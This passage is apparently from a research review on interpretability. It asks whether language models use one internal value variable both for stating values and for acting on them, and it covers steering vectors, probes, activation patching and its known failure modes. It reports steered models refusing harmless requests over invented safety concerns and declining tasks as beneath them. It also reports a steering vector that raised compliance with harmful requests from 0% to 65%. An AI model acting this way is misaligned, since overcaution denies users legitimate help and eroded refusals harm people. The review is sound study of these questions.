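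The researchers also point out that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, but concede that this is an argument rather than evidence, since compliance could correlate with the assistant's preferences anyway. Finally, they reply that steering affects the assistant too, and that neither extreme makes it compliant. The model refused harmless requests over invented safety concerns under strong negative steering and turned down some work as beneath it under strong positive steering.

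These replies make compliance with a persona an unlikely explanation for the choices between tasks, but they are less convincing for the open-ended results. A 5% push raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so the vector clearly weakens refusals. In the one pair of transcripts that the paper prints for the evil persona, the model was asked what makes a meaningful life. It declined to play the role without steering and answered as Kross with steering. Steering may therefore have made the model more evil mainly by stopping it from refusing the role.

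The six replies don't rule out another form of compliance. Every task in the experiment is a request, and adding the vector to its tokens might mark that request as the one to carry out. A reader commenting on the earlier report suggested something similar, a representation of what the next part of the text is likely to be about. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out.

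It would help to ask the model the opposite question, namely which task it would rather avoid. The model should name the steered task less often if the vector represents liking, and more often if the vector makes the task stand out.

### The missing link to stated values

The preference vector comes from choices, and every transfer test measures whether it also works for another persona's choices. The study therefore examines what personas share when they make choices. Even if all of a model's personas share one choice mechanism, the model could use a separate mechanism to describe its values.

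A few results do involve statements. In printed examples, the model rated its willingness to help from 1 to 10. It answered 0 under the strongest negative steering and 12 under the strongest positive steering. Both answers are off the scale, so the steered model was not carefully reporting a quantity. Steering the model's general enthusiasm could produce the same answers, and a few examples can't distinguish that from steering its preferences.

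In a more systematic test from the earlier report, the model rated 200 tasks in three answer formats. Steering along the preference direction moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". This worked in only two of the formats, and only when steering the token that starts the model's turn or the answer itself. Steering the task tokens, the method that changes choices, had no noticeable effect on ratings.

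That difference could mean that ratings and choices depend on separate mechanisms. A single mechanism could also produce it if a choice only requires raising one task relative to another, while a rating depends on an overall level that the model determines later. The report does not test whether a vector made from ratings can steer choices. It also does not check for general positivity, for example by asking how unpleasant each task would be. The same vector can move some statements and some choices, but approval or enthusiasm could account for the effect on statements.

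The vector separates true statements from false ones as well as liked tasks from disliked ones, much as the valence-assent axis does. It seems to represent something broad, such as how good an option is for the current character, so it wouldn't show whether a model gives honesty in particular the same weight in a questionnaire as in an email to a customer.

### Trait vectors made under a persona

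Researchers usually make vectors for character traits with the default assistant and then use them in all contexts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a typical method to 240 traits. For each trait, five pairs of system prompts are written, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. A judge scores how strongly the answers show the trait, and the vector is the mean difference between the two sets of answers.

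*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeated the extraction while the model played other characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes followed consistent patterns across traits and personas. The less similar two vectors for the same trait were, the more they differed in their steering effects and in how well they worked as probes.

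A persona could not have this effect just by shifting all activations by a fixed amount. If it adds the same vector p to the assertive answers and to the unassertive ones, the shift cancels:

(x₊ + p) − (x₋ + p) = x₊ − x₋

So the persona must change how assertive and unassertive answers differ. An assertive pirate and an assertive librarian use different words, and a mean difference includes all of that variation. Both vectors could reflect the same internal variable for assertiveness, combined with different habits of speech. Differences in vocabulary would also affect what steering does, so the link between the vectors and behaviour doesn't rule out a shared variable.

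This result is compatible with Gilg and colleagues' finding that one preference vector steers every persona, because they did not show that this vector is the best one for each persona. To compare the two findings directly, researchers would have to make a preference vector under each persona, steer every persona with every vector, and measure how much weaker the steering effect is when vector and persona don't match.

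A persona may also act after the model computes a trait. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, concludes that late layers control whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. If values worked similarly, two personas could share the variable for honesty and still behave differently, because later layers let the honest answer through under one persona and block it under the other. Vectors would then look shared in the early layers and specific to the persona in the late layers.

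### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A model can change character mid-conversation without a persona prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B as conversations went on.

They gave the model yes/no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. To track the probe, they used its score φ to define a margin:

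margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3.

In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. Within a few turns the margin was negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers, built in the same way, also reversed. The probes evidently tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the true or ethical one.

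Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to identify true answers under both rules. They then replayed two conversations in which a model gradually takes on a role. In one, it comes to describe itself as conscious, and in the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers also changed. After the chakra conversation, it got none of the chakra questions right, compared with 78% before, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

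The change seems to depend more on the model's role than on the subject. When the model argued each side of a debate in turn, the margin swung back and forth with the side. The margin barely moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. One extra exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, partly reversed the change, but the margin did not rise above zero. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly did.

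In both studies, the direction stays fixed and the readings along it change with the character. The findings look opposite because Gilg and colleagues compared the readings with the character's own preferences and counted a change of sign as a success, while Lampinen and colleagues compared them with the facts and counted it as a failure. A direction for "what the current character would endorse" would produce both results.

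A change in probe readings alone doesn't show that the direction's effect on behaviour has changed. Lampinen and colleagues read their probe after the answer had been given, so for steering they had to build another direction, which predicts from the token before the answer whether it will be "yes". Without a preceding conversation, steering along this direction made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often, while after the conversation about consciousness the effect was roughly the original one. They tested few conversations and did not identify the mechanism behind the reversal, but the chakra result shows that a steering vector's effect can change sign within a single model.

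This confounds comparisons of stated and enacted values. Researchers usually give a questionnaire in an empty conversation, but the shop's model may write its email after twenty messages from an angry customer. A vector from the questionnaire could fail on the email because the conversation has changed the model's role, even if both tasks depend on the same variable. To avoid this, researchers can place the questionnaire item and the decision at the same point in copies of the same conversation, under the same persona, and repeat the comparison at several points.

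## Activation patching and its known errors

In activation patching, a researcher stores an activation from a *donor* run, inserts it at the matching place in a *recipient* run, and measures how far the output moves from the recipient's original output towards the donor's. The model itself produced the inserted activation, whereas researchers construct steering vectors, which may put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

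The usual measure is the *recovered effect*:

recovered effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the shop's model must write an email that either admits the mistake or blames the courier. In the donor prompt, a refund would cost £5 and the log-odds of the honest email are 2. In the recipient prompt, a refund would cost £500 and the log-odds are −1. If the patch raises the recipient's log-odds to 0.5, the recovered effect is (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.5. A recovered effect of 0 would mean that the patch left the log-odds unchanged, and 1 would mean that it raised them to the donor's level.

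The score doesn't show what the activation represents. These two prompts differ only in the cost of the refund, so the patch may have carried over only the price. The score is also unstable when the two runs have similar outputs. If the donor's log-odds were −0.9, a rise of 0.2 would give a recovered effect of 2.

### Whole activations and single directions

Replacing a whole activation copies everything the model had computed at that place, including the topic, the format and perhaps the answer it was about to give. To be more specific, a researcher can replace only the part along one direction v, a vector of length one:

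h′ = h + (donor's reading − recipient's reading) × v

If the recipient's activation is (2, 1), its reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 2. Patching in a reading of 5 from a donor run changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4), the same result as steering with a strength of 3. The donor's reading determines the strength, but the patched activation combines two runs and may be a state that the model never reaches by itself.

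A researcher who doesn't know which direction to patch can train one. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the researcher proposes an algorithm the model might use and works out what the output should be after each patch. Gradient descent then looks for directions that produce those outputs when patched. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches that give the predicted output. Because training selects directions for producing these outputs, success on the training examples is no evidence that the model uses the direction.

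### Copying a choice between two tasks

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* includes an experiment that patched whole activations in Gemma-3-27B. The model chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 100, and saw each pair in both orders. The experiment copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from the run with one order into the run with the other. Copying it at every layer at once flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases.

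They then patched one layer at a time. The flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, above one half from layer 28 to layer 34, and near zero again at layer 35. Steering the task tokens works earlier, between layers 17 and 26. Together, these results suggest that the model first compares the tasks, then writes the outcome to the end-of-turn token, where later layers read it. Probes still predict preferences from that token after layer 35, even though changing it there no longer affects the choice.

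What the token stores is less clear. In a separate set of 200 cases, the flip rate was about 84% when the tasks stayed the same, 75% when the labels changed from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", and 31% when both of the recipient's tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. Gilg and colleagues infer that the token stores both the position of the chosen task and which task it is.

The reversed order makes this inference uncertain. Suppose the model prefers a maths problem to a poem in either order. It picks the maths problem from second place in the donor run and from first place in the recipient run. Copying "the maths problem" would leave the recipient's choice unchanged, so a flip would have to come from copying "the second task". If the model instead always picked whichever task came first, only copying the task itself could cause a flip. Separate flip rates for these two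 kinds of pair would show how much of the effect comes from copying the task and how much from copying its position.

If the token mostly stores a position, the patch copied a finished decision rather than how much the model liked each task. Either way, the experiment shows where the choice is stored, but not that the preference vector carries it.

### A patch that works along an unused direction

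Patching only the preference vector would be a more specific test, but such patches can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that has three internal numbers. With the numbers in a slightly different order from theirs, an input x gives

h = (x, 0, x)

output = h₁ + 2h₂

The output always equals x. The first number carries x, the second is always 0, and the third has no effect on the output. The table shows the result of patching a donor with x = −1 into a recipient with x = 1.

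| Part replaced | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 |

Patching along (0, 1, 1) has a recovered effect of 1, although patching the second or third number alone does nothing. Because the third number differs between the two runs, the patch moves the activation along the whole direction, which changes the second number and therefore the output. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the network stores x along (0, 1, 1).

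Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The donor and recipient prompts had the same names in opposite orders, and DAS looked for a direction that stores the order. A successful patch makes the model answer "John". The recovered effect would be useless because the right answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so they instead measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning the two names were tied.

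| Part replaced | In the neurons of layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the neuron direction does not change the layer's output, and the disconnected part of the residual stream direction does not influence the three attention heads that matter most for this task. Removing the disconnected part destroyed most of the effect in the neurons but little of it in the residual stream. Replacing all the neurons' activations at once made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in that layer, and its effect was even stronger.

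### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that removing the disconnected part also counts against (1, 0, 0), the direction that carries x in the small network. The output weights are (1, 2, 0), so only the (0.2, 0.4, 0) part of that direction affects the output, and patching along that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect.

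By the same calculation, the misleading direction (0, 1, 1) keeps 40% of the effect, so it scores higher on the check than the genuine one. If the researcher rescales what remains to length one, both directions keep the whole effect. With or without rescaling, the check can't identify the misleading direction in this network. The network is an extreme case, because its output is a single number and so depends on only one direction. The check is more informative for the GPT-2 layer, which has 768 outputs.

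Their other theoretical objection is that the network can be described in another way:

output = h₁ + (h₂ + h₃) + (h₂ − h₃) = x + x − x

In this description, the direction (0, 1, 1) holds a real copy of x, and another copy normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept this description for the small network but find it implausible in real models, where every unused layer between two communicating parts would probably need such a cancelling pair.

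Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 patch was a failure rather than an illusion, because it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. They reproduced this figure and the much higher success rate in the residual stream. They add that the score can mislead, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction. But the patch had a real effect, even if it rarely changed the answer. The model usually started with a clear preference, and a 46.7% reduction from its average preference would lower the right name's probability, relative to the wrong one, from about 97% to 87%.

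The reply makes a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may produce only that one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where they tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

The result with random weights matters most for deciding whether a model ordinarily uses a direction. If a search succeeds equally well when random weights replace the layer's learned weights, its success is not evidence about what the layer learned. Researchers can repeat their search with random weights as a control. They can also compare patching along the direction with patching the whole activation, and work in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

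### Activations outside their normal range

The misleading patch in the small network set the second number to −1, although it is 0 in every ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create activations the model would not normally produce.

Patching can combine parts of two normal activations into one that is unusual for the model. Suppose a model's activations for one class all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unusual activations in practice when they replicated patching with mean differences, reconstruction with sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS.

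An unusual activation is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it can also trigger a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, and the output may then change as predicted for the wrong reason. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to control the model, but it should matter to a researcher asking how the model normally decides. Grant and colleagues propose training DAS with an added penalty that keeps patched activations closer to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

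Measuring how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones is a poor check on patching results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed a later layer out of its normal state. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to identify exactly which successful patches depended on them.

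One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Patches that succeeded there through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than those that succeeded properly. Two common distance measures had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting the hidden-pathway patches, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Liu and Chen got better results by checking later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This detected the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. No check they tried was reliable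 for such combinations.

Training the direction to be patched, as DAS does, makes the problem worse. When DAS searched a model with the more visible kind of hidden pathway, most of the effect came through those pathways in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

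These pathways were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This low rate is reassuring only about out-of-range neurons, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes when the planted pathway used an unusual combination. The rate was also much higher in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main directions of variation. About 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task then relied on neurons outside their normal range.

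### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally looks for linear directions in a model's activations. A model might store a variable in a more complicated way, so some researchers let the search use a flexible *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one of the new coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations.

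*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on this map, almost any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation at each layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table, doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. It identifies the two inputs from their activations, looks up the answer that the proposed algorithm would give after the swap, and supplies an activation that produces that answer.

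Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the task with two names and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

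With a map like this, a researcher could find one "honesty" variable behind a model's statements and decisions even if the two had separate mechanisms. Testing the map on new material reduces this risk. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the map.

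A linear map is a safer starting point, but it assumes that the model stores the variable along straight directions. The problem can still occur with a linear map, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

### When a used component looks unnecessary

Besides succeeding for the wrong reason, a patch can fail on a component that the model uses, because another component carries the same information.

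Suppose the shop's model keeps two copies of its weight on honesty, a and b, and the log-odds of the honest email equal the larger of the two. Both copies are 2 in one run and −1 in another, and the researcher patches only a.

| Donor | Recipient | Values after patching a | Output | Recovered effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both −1 | Both 2 | a = −1, b = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both 2 | Both −1 | a = 2, b = −1 | 2 | 1 |

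Component a seems either irrelevant or solely responsible for the effect, depending on which run is the donor. Patching in both directions reveals the discrepancy, and patching components a and b together recovers the whole effect in either direction. Some models also have normally inactive backup components that take over when another component stops working, so a single patch can also miss the original component's role.

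Real models seem to carry the same information along several directions. In an unmodified Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the original DAS direction and the main direction of variation, and DAS still changed 24–33% of answers on average, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The simplest explanation is that genuine information about the answer remained along other directions.

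Redundancy could also explain why removing the preference vector from Gemma left almost all its choices unchanged. After removing this direction, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe. Across 20 persona prompts, its scores had a median correlation of 0.55 with the persona's preferences, compared with 0.58 for the original probe. These correlations don't show that the model uses either direction. Gilg and colleagues also note that removing any one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to affect the model's choices.

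A better test would patch a growing set of such directions and compare each set's effect with that of random directions that change the activation by the same amount. If choices shift only once the set includes several preference directions, redundancy is a good explanation for the earlier failure. But larger sets carry over more unrelated information, such as the topic or the position of the chosen task, so researchers need donor and recipient prompts that match in everything except the preference.

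## A patching test between value statements and decisions

If a model uses one honesty variable for both statements and decisions, patching activations from the questionnaire into the email task should shift the shop's email toward the stance the model took in the questionnaire. Patching in the other direction should shift the questionnaire answer toward the stance behind the email. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for any value. A few experiments come close, and their weaknesses show what the test needs.

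### The closest existing experiments

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, patched between decisions and self-reports by switching trained weights on and off instead of copying activations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden random preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In separate prompts, they asked the model to report those preferences as numbers. Early in training, its choices followed the intended preferences (correlation 0.82), but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. The correlation between reports and choices later reached 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports.

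The researchers then trained small add-ons for new characters, 32 on the early version of the model and 32 on the later one. They ranked each add-on's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task this restored. Add-ons with accurate reports needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices to restore the same share of the effect.

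This is good evidence that the accurate models use more of the same weights for both tasks. It doesn't show that they use the same variable, because one matrix can carry different information in each task, and the measure counts any change in the model's predictions. All the accurate add-ons were also attached to the later version of the model, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the result.

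*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject but used steering and removal instead of patching. It compared four models' questionnaire answers about risk with their choices in two gambling tasks, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-loving people clearly changed the answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none of 40. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed choices in all 16 tests but answers only weakly. Vectors made from task instructions changed both, but kept only 32% of their effect on choices after the researchers removed cues such as large quantities.

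These results favour separate mechanisms, but the vectors made from choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved from one gambling task to the other. If a vector barely transfers from a card task to a balloon task, its failure to change questionnaire answers is weak evidence of a separation between statements and decisions in particular. A patching test should therefore also measure transfer between two different decisions that involve the same value, as a benchmark.

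Kocielnik and colleagues also removed from the vectors for one kind of output any component along the vectors for the other, and the resulting vectors kept 92–102% of their effects. But the two groups were already nearly perpendicular, so the removal barely changed the vectors, and the result adds little to what the angles showed.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used patching to compare moral judgments with refusals in OLMo-3. It copied increasingly large slices of a moral subspace between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. The effect on judgments kept growing as the slice widened, while the effect on refusals levelled off after a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusals lay outside the moral subspace. However, all the patches went from one request to another, and none copied a state from a judgment into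 a refusal.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found a mechanism that does work across contexts. They gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Using one kind of context, they trained a subspace to control which colour the model reports, and it also worked for other kinds, such as beliefs and past times. But a separate subspace changed a conclusion drawn from the colour. A model could easily also use different subspaces to state that it values honesty and to decide whether to be honest.

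A change of answer format can also prevent transfer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for attention heads that represent relations such as "opposite of". Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The heads with the largest effect on answers were almost entirely different from those that encoded the relation consistently across formats. A vector built from the high-effect heads on multiple-choice prompts should have made Llama-3.1-70B answer "salty" with "sweet", but instead it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. A vector built from the consistent heads did favour "sweet". Similarly, a search for the strongest effect within questionnaires could find components that handle filling in questionnaires and miss a weaker variable that the model uses for both questionnaires and decisions.

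### Prompts that differ only in stance

The scenarios in Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Principled Under Pressure*, are a good template for the prompts. Each of the 248 scenarios has two versions, one in which the model acts and one in which it judges. For example, the model either plays "Dana", a hospital administrator who must report waiting times and will lose her job if they are too long, or reads about Dana and says which option is right. Both versions have the same facts, sentence order and options, and their lengths differ by at most 15%. These pairs already compare stated with enacted values, though a full test should add ordinary questionnaire items. For patching, the model should also answer both versions immediately with a letter, because in the original study it reasoned before judging but not before acting.

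It is harder to vary how much weight the model gives to honesty. If the prompt tells the model to value honesty, its response may partly reflect compliance with the instruction, and making the refund more expensive can change the decision without changing the weight on honesty. One solution is to have the model play a character, such as Maya, who answers the shop's email, and change a single sentence of her biography. The sentence could say that she once noticed a supplier had paid twice and either reported it or kept quiet. Neither version mentions honesty or tells the model what to do.

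The researcher would cross seven two-way choices:

- questionnaire or decision
- Maya reported the overpayment or kept quiet
- a shop or a family setting
- either order of the options
- wording with or without the word "honest"
- "yes" or "no" as the honest answer
- Maya or another character

This gives 128 versions of each scenario. Neither the topic nor the answer then predicts the stance, as with crossed data for probes. Researchers still have to check the model's answers to confirm that the biography changed its stance.

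A stricter version of the test uses fine-tuning. Following Atkinson and colleagues, a researcher could give characters random weights on honesty and train the model only on the characters' decisions, so that a name would be the only thing in the prompt that reveals the character's weight. Both versions should end by testing the default assistant, without a biography, on questions where its stance varies naturally, because a result about Maya may not hold for the assistant.

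Choosing layers, fitting the subspace and running the final test each need their own scenarios. For example, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 questions from one benchmark to choose the layers for its patching experiments, then fixed those layers before testing on 512 questions from another.

### Where to patch

The researcher should start within each task, copying whole activations between the two versions of Maya, first in questionnaires and then in decisions, and noting at which layers and tokens this changes the answer. If patching doesn't work within a task, there is no point in trying it between tasks. Where it works, the researcher fits one small linear subspace on questionnaires and another on decisions, then tests both on new scenarios.

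A questionnaire item and a customer's complaint have different words and lengths, so matching their tokens is awkward, though there are several ways to do it.

| Place to patch | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | Every prompt has one | It may hold only the letter the model is about to choose |
| A passage that appears in both prompts | Every token has an exact partner | The task instruction must come before the passage |
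| The same neutral sentence added to both prompts | Exact partners in otherwise unlike prompts | The model may store nothing relevant there |
| An average over a passage | The passages can differ in length | It loses information held at particular tokens |

The instruction must come first because a language model's activation at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. If Maya's biography came before the instruction, the biography's activations would be identical in both tasks. Copying them would transfer her whole history before the model had started either task, and the researcher might mistake that transfer for a shared value. Atkinson and colleagues put the instruction first and followed it with the same pair of options in both tasks. Steele and colleagues added a neutral clause, such as "Consider the cup", and patched at its last word.

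Patching can also pair tokens that play the same role in prompts of different lengths. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copied activations between matching roles, from prompts with ten examples of a pattern into prompts with one. Accuracy on one pattern rose from 17% to 88%.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that the effective place to patch moved from the subject of a sentence in early layers to the final token in late ones. Researchers should therefore search layers and tokens together, and check the architecture first. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information from earlier layers, so later computation doesn't use activations from layer 23 onwards at any token but the last. Patching those unused activations would fail, whatever they represented.

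This test needs extra care with models that reason at length before acting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid of rooms. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision redirected its action, while the activation edits they tried during reasoning had limited effect. A patch made before such a model starts to reason could fail because the model works out its decision again in the text. Making the model answer immediately avoids this problem, but the result may not apply when the model reasons.

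### Copying between tasks

The recovered effect is usually measured by comparing the patched output with the donor's. Here the donor's output is a questionnaire answer and the recipient's is an email, so the researcher needs a reference on the email's scale. One option is the choice the model makes in the same decision when the biography says that Maya reported the overpayment. A recovered effect of 1 then means that the patch changed the decision as much as changing the biography did.

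The most important control is a donor on the same topic with the opposite stance, because a patch can change the output without transferring the stance. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar problem with arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling five attention heads damaged the model's sums with clock times, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying it from a donor that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the patch had carried over something general about the prompts rather than the instruction to add.

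Researchers also need to record which answer a patch favours. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, copied activations from texts that name an emotion into texts that only imply one. Patches succeeded in six or seven of the eight pairs with matching emotions and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. Keeman concludes that the patch carried a general signal of emotional importance, which helped the model recognise the emotion in the recipient text. However, the paper defines success as a shift towards the donor text's emotion, so the 17 successes would instead show that the specific emotion transferred.

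Several other controls are necessary:

- **A donor for another value.** Creativity is a good choice because it should have little effect on honesty.
- **A random subspace of the same size.** It should move the activation as far as the real patch does.
- **Everything except the candidate subspace.** If copying the rest of the activation transfers the stance just as well, the candidate is at most one of several carriers.
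- **An email choice that doesn't involve honesty.** For example, both drafts could admit the mistake but differ in tone.
- **The recipient's own activation.** Copying it back should change nothing.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) set its criterion for specificity in advance. A patch counted as specific only if it shifted the decision by more than 1 nat when a constraint applied and by no more than 1 nat when the researchers had removed it.

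The candidate must also affect the model's answers in ordinary runs. To test this, the researcher can replace its reading with the average over many runs of the same task, then check whether Maya's history makes less difference to both the questionnaire and the email. A smaller difference in both could still come from general damage to the model. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for features such as quantities and response format from the models' activations, steering vectors almost stopped changing self-reports, while removing random directions left 99% of the effect. But the removal also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted their ability to answer. Testing the model on unrelated multiple-choice questions would help detect such damage.

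### Predictions under five explanations

Suppose the recipient is a decision in which Maya kept quiet about the overpayment and the model leans slightly towards blaming the courier. The table gives the expected effect on the email when the donors are questionnaire runs. In every row except the fourth, the honest answer is "yes" as often as "no".

| Comparison | Shared value variable | Separate mechanisms, correlated inputs | Topic recognition | General approval | Instruction compliance |
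|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor that endorses honesty, against one that rejects it | More honest | More honest or no difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| The same, but the endorsing donor acts dishonestly in its own scenario | More honest | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Donor that rejects honesty, against no patch | No difference | No difference | More honest | No difference | No difference |
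| Donor that answers "yes", against one that answers "no" with the same stance | No difference | No difference | No difference | More "yes" answers | No difference |
| Donor that obeys an instruction to value honesty, against one that ignores it; the email prompt calls honesty unimportant | More honest | More honest or no difference | No difference | No difference | Less honest |

Separate mechanisms are the hardest explanation to rule out, because the model might compute both a statement variable and a decision variable from Maya's history even when it is only answering a questionnaire. A patch that copied both variables would then make the email more honest, even though statements and decisions relied on separate variables.

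Donor runs in which the model endorses honesty but acts dishonestly can distinguish the two explanations. If the mechanisms are separate, such a run has a high statement variable and a low decision variable, and copying both should leave the email dishonest. If both tasks use one variable, and something else, such as the cost of a refund, overrode it in the donor's scenario, copying that variable should make the email more honest. In *Principled Under Pressure*, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the screened scenarios. Researchers should keep only disagreements that persist over repeated answers and paraphrases, or they will mostly select random slips.

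The predictions should also hold for patches from decisions to questionnaires. If patching works in only one direction, a likely explanation is that the candidate includes something that only one of the tasks uses.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a patch, the log-odds of the honest email are −1 when Maya kept quiet about the overpayment and 2 when she reported it, a difference of 3. The researcher patches the candidate subspace into the run where Maya kept quiet.

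| Donor | Log-odds of the honest email | Recovered effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Decision in which Maya reported the overpayment | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Questionnaire that endorses honesty | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Questionnaire on the same topic that rejects honesty | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The cross-context effect of 0.45 is three-quarters of the within-context effect of 0.60, but most of it is not evidence of sharing. Patching from the questionnaire that endorses honesty raises the probability of the honest email from 27% to 59%. Patching from the one that rejects honesty also raises it, to 55%, which is an effect of 0.40. Only the difference of 0.05, about 8% of the within-context effect, depends on the stance. The other 0.40 is common to both stances, so it can't be the weight on honesty.

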